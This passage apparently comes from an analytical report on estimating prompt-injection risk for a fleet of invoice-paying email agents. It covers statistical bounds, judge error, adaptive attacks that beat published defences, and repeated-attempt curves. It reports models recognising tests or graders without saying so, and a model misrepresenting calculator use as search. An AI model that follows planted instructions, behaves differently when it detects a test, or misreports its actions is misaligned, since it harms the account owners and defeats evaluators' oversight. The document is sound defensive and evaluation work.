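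Five clean runs only bound a prompt's failure rate at 45%, so a few runs of many prompts can measure the average well and still miss half the prompts that can fail. An attacker who finds one of those will keep using it. The benchmark tested harmful requests, so its percentages don't carry over to prompt injection. The hidden failures were partly predictable. A model trained on the early results ranked the prompts that had passed by their risk of failure, and the top 10% contained a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures. A tester with a limited budget should therefore repeat the scenarios that resemble known failures.

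### Six thousand emails from the public

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger test without failures. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying emails. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret.

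If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.05% per attempt. One person's emails probably resemble each other, however, and counting people instead of attempts gives a bound of 0.15% per person. Either figure would be good news for the fleet, but both describe only the people who took part. Suppose one attacker in 5,000 has a method that nearly always works. There is a 67% chance that a pool of 2,000 people would include no such attacker, and the challenge would then have had the same result. That attacker could still use the method on all 10,000 agents in the fleet.

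Willison draws a similar conclusion. He thinks training by AI developers has made injection much harder, but that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, so he advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The challenge also tested only one goal, and an assistant that protects a secrets file may be less careful about a plausible change to a supplier's bank details.

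### Inputs that the test leaves out

A bound applies to the kind of input that the test sampled. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. The cost of a mismatch can be large. If a share *w* of the deployment's inputs is of a kind that the test could not have included, then

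upper bound on the overall failure rate = (1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

because the agent might fail on every one of the missing inputs. More trials reduce only the first term. In the example fleet, one message in 10,000 carries an attack. If the company tests its agents on mail that a filter has already cleaned, *w* is 1 in 10,000, and no number of clean trials can push the bound below that. The assumed rate of compromise is one in five million messages, 500 times lower.

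A related problem is that a model may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from ordinary use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of standard tests. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

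These figures measure how often models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised trials count. With 99% recognition, three million clean trials would count as only 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. Developers look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested less often than three other recent Claude models, but analyses of its internal activity detected cases in which it was aware of a grader and did not mention it.

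When a model recognizes a prompt injection test, whether the result is valid depends on which clue it noticed. A model that ignores the attack email because it looks artificial would also ignore a similar email from a real thief, so the result is valid. But if the model is cautious because the mailbox is empty or the bank is invented, it may not be cautious with a real mailbox or bank.

### When the judge is wrong

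In large tests, another language model usually judges whether each trial was a failure, and its error rate can exceed the failure rate being measured. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trials. A million trials would then include about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Even if the judge caught every real failure, the measured rate would be about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times too high.

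The test would also miss a change in the true rate. If the number of real failures doubled to 20, the expected number of flags would rise from 1,010 to 1,020, while chance alone moves the count by about 32 in either direction. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve this, because the tester would need a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Measuring that rate with a standard error of half the true failure rate would take about 40 million harmless trials with known correct labels.

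Having people recheck the 1,010 flagged trials takes far less work. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the judge missed. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human on 200 responses. The two agreed on 80%, about 19% of the judge's flags were wrong, and the judge missed 24% of the failures that the human found. If a judge misses 24% of failures at random, bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3.9 million clean trials instead of three million. If it always misses one type of failure, running more trials will not reveal that type.

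A programmatic check avoids much of this error when the harm leaves a definite trace. Anthropic used one in its browser test, and the example company could compare every payment in a test with a list of approved accounts. Such a check finds only the harms its designers thought of, so the payment check would miss an agent that pays the right account but forwards the invoice to a stranger.

### The case against certification by testing

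Engineers debated the limits of clean tests decades ago, when software took over functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini separately argued that testing cannot certify the failure rates that such systems require. Their shared argument runs as follows:

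1. Some systems need extremely low failure rates, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.
2. A tester who only runs the software and checks its output learns about its failure rate in proportion to the time it runs.
3. The time needed for such low rates is far longer than any feasible test.
4. The known ways to shorten the test depend on assumptions that would themselves take too much testing to confirm.
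5. Testing therefore cannot establish that such a system meets its requirement, even if it does.

Butler and Finelli support the claim about time with the example of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

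Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement is a proposed shortcut with diminishing returns. The most frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that average had grown less than fourfold, but the total testing time was 70 times the new average.

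Another approach is to run several versions of a program and let them vote, assuming they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found many more joint failures than independence predicts.

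The objection that testing would take too long is weaker for agents. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast tests can work for systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and each trial takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 1.3 years. An agent in the example fleet reads only 100 messages a day, and a company can test many copies at once. Irarrázaval spent about $500 on model use for 6,000 attempts, or about 8 cents each. At that price, three million trials would cost $250,000, which a large company can afford. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would cost $250 million.

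Cheap trials do not guarantee good evidence, however. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective by Littlewood and Strigini, says that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test setup and the judge, rather than test length, now limited confidence. It adds that they had not set a universal numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The concern about test setup applies well to agents, because a company can buy three million trials but would struggle to find three million attacks that differ from one another and resemble those it will face.

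### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would object that the argument ignores everything known before the test. They would start with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate, and update it with the test result. Unlike the 95% bound, the updated distribution gives the probability that the agent will keep working.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach but show that it still doesn't let an analyst certify very low failure rates. If the analyst initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand hours and only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

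A more confident prior gives a higher estimate of reliability, but mostly because the prior already assumes it. In one example, an analyst has seen a system run for only a thousand hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million. One prior that produces this result already gave the system a 46% chance before the test began.

The shape of the prior matters as much as its confidence. Suppose two analysts each start with a 50% belief that an agent can never fail in scenarios like Anthropic's, and both see 129 independent clean trials. If the agent can fail, the first analyst considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, while the second thinks the rate is 0.1%. After the test, the first is 99.2% sure that the agent is perfect, and the second is 53% sure. The test rules out most of the high rates that the first analyst considered plausible,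 but it is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

A strong prior therefore needs separate evidence. The developer's record can provide some, but it builds confidence slowly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an analyst who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should give the next product a chance of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successful releases would justify 86%, and only if the sixth product is similar to the others. The design can also provide evidence. A short piece of ordinary code that blocks payments above $10,000 could plausibly be free of faults, but a language model's design gives no such reason to believe it is faultless, because the model reads instructions and data as one sequence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep an important role in such claims (*Toward a Formalism for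 Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011), so an analyst should at least state the prior openly enough for others to dispute it.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation addresses the mismatch between test and deployment by drawing its inputs from real use. Williams and colleagues took ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept the text up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in actual use, and also applied the method to earlier releases. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

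OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation's predictions of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. Overall, its predictions were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

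The method also made the test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools act on accounts and files that keep changing. For 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and records of past tool calls. A model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

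OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but leave this to future work.

This limit is too coarse for the example fleet. A compromise that occurred once in 200,000 messages would happen 1,825 times a year, 25 times the assumed number. A full day's mail is a million messages, about 100 of which are attacks. If the company replayed that mail to a new model, the replay would show no compromises 82% of the time at the assumed rates, and even then the bound would allow about 1,100 compromises a year. The mail would also contain only attacks written before the new model was in use, so even a much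 longer replay would give no bound for attackers who adapt to that model.

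## The success rate of an attacker who tries again

The example fleet's 0.2% chance of compromise depends on which attacks are used and how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attacker can choose a text, watch what happens and choose again. The figure is incomplete without this information.

### Which attacks the probability covers

Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that an agent follows the planted instruction in a text *x*. A published "attack success rate" can then mean quite different things:

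- The frequency under a fixed set is the average of *q*(*x*) over a stated list of attacks.
- The frequency under a budget is the chance that an attacker with a stated method and *k* attempts succeeds at least once.
- The worst case is the highest *q*(*x*) among all the texts an attacker could write.

Suppose an agent always obeys one text on a list of 100 and always ignores the other 99. Its failure rate over the whole list is 1%. An attacker who tries 15 different texts from the list at random has a 15% chance of finding the one that works, and an attacker who already knows which text works always succeeds.

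OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a budget of *n* attempts in its jailbreak tests, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Nobody can calculate the worst case for a language model, because there are far too many texts to try. Each successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search doesn't show that nothing worse exists.

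### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attacker adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

Existing types of attack were enough. The researchers used a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended model, keeps the promising ones and builds the next batch from them. In one version, a language model wrote the candidates and learned from its scores. In another, a genetic algorithm mutated the best texts. A third used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the model's output, but they found this unreliable. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences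 by hand.

Their results for two simple defences show the effect most clearly. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The contestants found another 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

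A fixed set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier model when they were published. A defender who knows the set can block its wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. A defence called RPO, for example, uses previously generated attacks to optimise a protective prompt against jailbreaks. The adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences.

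In earlier research on image classifiers, variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defences. Those attacks were algorithms that needed little computation. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still often do better, so a convincing test of a defence needs both automated and human attackers.

However, the 90% figure is not a forecast, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken. They gave their attackers ample computing power, chose a promising attack for each defence and tested each defence alone. They deliberately did not study how much effort the attacks took. If each of the example fleet's 36,500 yearly attacks had a 95% chance of success, thieves would empty about 9,700 of the 10,000 agents and take $97 million. For that to happen, every attacker would need to have tuned the attack to the fleet's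 defences, as the researchers did.

### How much more attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the fleet's success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, a 33% chance in 200 and an 86% chance in 1,000. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 can be used to check the formula. The tests in coding environments used Shade, an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, that rate would have produced at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

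The formula also fails on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 20.0%.

| Test and model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
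|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 200 | 40 of 40 scenarios | 23 of 40 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The errors are all in the same direction because some scenarios are weaker than others. In the computer-use test, every success came from a single scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5%, which gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. The average across all 14 scenarios was 0.54%, well below the rate in that scenario and above the observed rate of zero in the other 13.

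If each scenario has its own constant chance that an attack succeeds, applying the formula to the average chance can overstate, but not understate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could exceed the formula's estimate, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than early ones. These totals show no such learning, but they don't rule it out, because differences between scenarios could offset its effect.

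### A model for scenarios that differ

The beta-binomial model lets the chance of success vary. It draws each scenario's chance from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, β₁ and β₂. The average chance per attempt is β₁/(β₁ + β₂), and the share of scenarios that fall within *k* attempts is

1 − ∏ (β₂ + *i*)/(β₁ + β₂ + *i*), with *i* running from 0 to *k* − 1

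Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. The factors rise towards 1 because a scenario in which many attempts have failed is probably hard to attack. The correlation ρ from the formula for effective sample size is 1/(β₁ + β₂ + 1).

With β₁ = 0.21 and β₂ = 38, the model reproduces both coding results for Opus 5: success on 0.56% of attempts and in 13 scenarios. In this fit, the most vulnerable tenth of scenarios accounts for about 60% of all successes, while in a third of scenarios an attempt has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. The correlation between attempts in the same scenario is only 0.026, but over 200 attempts per scenario it halves the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, β₁ = 0.15 and β₂ = 4.6 reproduce the 3.1% and 20.0% success rates.

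A model with two parameters can easily match two numbers, so these fits do not show that the beta distribution is right. A cruder model, in which attempts succeed 1.7% of the time in 13 scenarios and never in the other 27, fits the coding data equally well. Under that model, an attacker who makes 200 attempts per scenario should succeed at least once in nearly all of the 13. With 2,000 attempts, the beta-binomial predicts at least one success in 23 of the 40 scenarios, while the cruder model still predicts 13.

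An older result gives a better test because it has three points on the curve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A beta-binomial fitted to the first two figures predicts 85% at 100 attempts, which is closer than the 99% predicted if attempts are independent, but still much too high. The cruder model fits all three figures closely, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63% if each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

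A curve can level off because the remaining scenarios are safe or because the attacker has run out of ideas, so the leveling off doesn't show that a third of those scenarios were safe. The current benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario on average. If none of them works in a scenario, repeating them will rarely help, though a new idea might. A repeated-attempt curve is therefore reliable only up to the number of attempts the testers made, and only for the method they used.

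### Scores by model and surface

Comparisons between models depend on the surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works. Anthropic reports these success rates per attempt for four of its models, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
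| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in coding but nearly the least robust in the browser, where attackers' success rate was 66 times higher. A company that chose it for a browsing agent because of its coding score would have made a bad mistake, at least if it ran the model without safeguards. Earlier models' results varied as widely between environments. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that in graphical computer use an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

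The columns differ in how the attacks were made as well as in surface. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, while Shade, Gray Swan's attacker, produced those in the other two columns. For the coding test, Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran its attacks on the new models. Some of Opus 5's apparent strength in coding may therefore come from facing attacks developed against other models. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised directly against the test cases.

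The Gray Swan benchmark allows comparisons between developers. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the attacks aim at harm such as data theft or unintended payments. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Among models not made by Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

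These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the ranking. However, it tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may include safeguards, which would favour the rivals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because the attacks came from a competition in which contestants attacked that model. If the example fleet's chance of compromise were 3.1%, the rate for a single attempt against Sol, instead of 0.2%, its expected yearly loss would be $11.3 million instead of $730,000.

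The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, even though Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on the danger of relying on one. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked across several models, which makes the benchmark harder than most fixed sets. But any fixed set becomes less useful over time. Anthropic has already retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

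Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on a newer set of 1,810 attacks. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, 8.5% of attackers would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on this set and 20.0% on the older one in Anthropic's report, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on the same set, and Opus 5's was a tenth. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, unless the newer attacks suit OpenAI's models better.

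OpenAI's own tests give a different ranking. The attacker is GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model that OpenAI also uses to train its models' defences. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red, but by far the least robust on the Gray Swan benchmark. Each ranking holds for the attacker used in that test, so a company choosing between the models would have to decide which attacker is more like the ones likely to target its mail.

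GPT-Red's success rate against Astra was 0.21%, about an eighteenth of its rate against Sol. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, so the gap between these ratios is hard to interpret, but we would expect such a gap if training against one attacker protects less well against others. TechRepublic says that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

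Newer models have only partly changed this. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it published, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The company's cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched its leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. A company that runs 10,000 agents has reason to prefer a cheap model, so this difference could matter more than the leading models' scores.

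### Test attackers and real ones

A serious objection to using any of these rates for a real deployment is that, as Anthropic points out, the attackers in its adaptive tests optimise against the test scenarios and get many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt may give the attack away.

A simple calculation shows how much detection could help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a chance *d* of leading the company to block the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

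*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If *p* is 0.2% and the company notices one failed attempt in ten, the attacker has at most about a 2% chance of succeeding, however many attempts they plan. If the company notices only one in a hundred, the limit rises to 17%. If it never notices, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds.

This protection depends on attempts arriving one after another from someone the company can recognise. An attacker who writes to all 10,000 agents in the same minute, from many addresses, will finish before the first block takes effect. At 0.2% per attempt, that would cause 20 compromises on average and cost $200,000. Attackers can also practise where the company cannot see them, by buying access to the same model and building a rough copy of an email agent that pays invoices. They would still have to guess the company's instructions and filters.

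Reuse changes the economics too. Anthropic notes that one payload on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. Some automated attacks are expensive to prepare. GCG, a well-known gradient method, makes 256,000 queries to optimise one short string. At 8 cents each, roughly what an attempt cost in the public email challenge against Claude Opus 4.6, this would come to about $20,000. No thief would pay that to reach a single agent's $10,000, but it is little compared with the $100 million that the whole fleet can lose. (GCG needs access to a model's internals, so the attacker would have to run it on an open model and hope that the result also worked on the fleet's.)

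The objection is therefore weaker for an email fleet than it first appears. Repeated attempts are easy because anyone can send email to the mailboxes. Real attackers lack knowledge of the defences and quick feedback, but both are easier to get when thousands of agents share one setup. An assumed limit of 15 or 200 attempts is probably too high for a casual thief and too low for a determined one.

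The same distinction affects how a company should use counts of attacks in the wild. Khodayari and colleagues counted stock phrases on the web, while the Gray Swan attacks were selected from a competition because they work on several models. The fleet's risk chain may multiply the number of crude attacks by the success rate of skilled ones, which would mix two different populations of attacks.

Suppose that 99% of the fleet's 36,500 attacks are stock phrases that never work on a current model, and that the other 365 come from practised attackers who succeed 20% of the time. The fleet would still suffer 73 compromises a year, and the average success rate would still be 0.2%. Doubling the number of stock-phrase attacks would not change the loss, but another 365 skilled attacks would add $730,000. A filter that removed every stock phrase would cut the number of attacks by 99% without reducing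 the loss. To estimate next year's loss, the company would have to count the skilled attempts separately, for example by having people review a sample of blocked messages and record which were written for an agent like its own.

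## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates that would take millions of trials to measure directly. Each replaces the missing observations with an assumption, such as that the riskiest inputs follow a smooth trend or that severe failures develop from milder ones. The estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds. Most of the published evidence comes from chatbots answering a single message.

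### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The example fleet's 0.2% chance of compromise per attack could arise in two ways. Failure could depend on a rare input, if one attack email in 500 compromises an agent every time and the others never do. It could also be a rare output from an ordinary input, if every attack email compromises an agent once in 500 readings. This second case is possible because language models generate text partly at random, so the same email can produce different responses.

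A company that sent 1,500 different attack emails to its agents, once each, would expect three compromises whether failures are rare outputs or come from rare inputs. The outcomes differ when a thief sends one email to all 10,000 agents. If failures are rare outputs, about 20 agents pay. If they come from rare inputs, there is a 1-in-500 chance that all 10,000 pay, and otherwise none does. Running one email thousands of times measures rare outputs well, but gives no information about a rare input that nobody at the company has thought of.

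Many chatbots seem to give harmful answers on rare occasions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. With the same change, Phi-4's figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

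Some of this rise may be judge error. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer, so the judge must have wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

The two kinds of rarity can also occur together. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one attack email may therefore be a poor guide to the same attack worded differently.

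### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of rare outputs to forecast failures on rare inputs. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it receives that query. For an attack email, this is the chance *q*(*x*) that an agent follows the planted instruction. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a single trial, but it is far more likely to cause a failure than one at 0.0001%. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast how fast the risk grows with the number of queries.

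The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *q*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score that one query in *n* exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to *q* = exp(−exp(−ψ))

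A straight line here means the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues expect this tail partly by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink with more training, so the choice needs experimental support.

Suppose the company tests 999 attack emails. The most effective one works 1% of the time and the tenth most effective works 0.01%. The usual estimate of *S* for the *i*-th highest of *M* scores is *i*/(*M* + 1), which gives 1 in 1,000 for the top email and 1 in 100 for the tenth. If the eight scores in between lie on the line joining these two points, the fit gives *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −11.98.

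| One email in | Score ψ | Chance of compromise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | test |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 36,500 | −0.44 | 21% | forecast |

With these numbers, each tenfold increase in the number of emails changes the forecast success rate of the most effective one to its square root. The forecast for the most effective of a year's 36,500 attacks is 21%, although nothing in the test worked more than 1% of the time. This forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the top email had worked 3% of the time and the other nine had stayed the same, the refitted line would give 41%.

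Measuring the scores can be expensive. To detect a 0.01% chance by repetition, the company would have to run each email at least 10,000 times, or about 10 million runs in all. At 8 cents per attempt, as in the public email challenge, that would cost about $800,000. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This underestimates the probability of any behaviour that can take many forms, such as a compromise.

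They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within an order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a lognormal fit to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than one order of magnitude were off by more than three on average.

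The method underestimated the risk less often than the lognormal fit did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *q*(*xᵢ*)). This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

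None of the forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The researchers expect the trend to hold up to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. They also report that in one application, their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

### When the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of this method come from. The forecast score minus the highest score that actually occurs is approximately

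rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term is noise from the small size of the test. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts too high on average. The curvature term appears when the tail isn't exponential. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly. The occupancy term comes from a kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

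For an email fleet, occupancy is the most worrying of these. Suppose one attack in 10,000 uses a new technique. A test of 999 attacks has a 90% chance of missing it, while a year's 36,500 attacks have a 97% chance of including it. If the test misses it, the fitted line describes only the older techniques, even if it fits them well.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high, perhaps because their queries for each substance all came from one generating prompt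 and were more alike than real users' messages are. Attack emails from many independent thieves would probably be at least as varied as the toxic prompts.

Fitting a better curve won't help if common inputs carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the AI model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This can make the model more predictable but less safe. In a trial without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of a leaked secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of their method blocks adjustments that would raise an input's risk.

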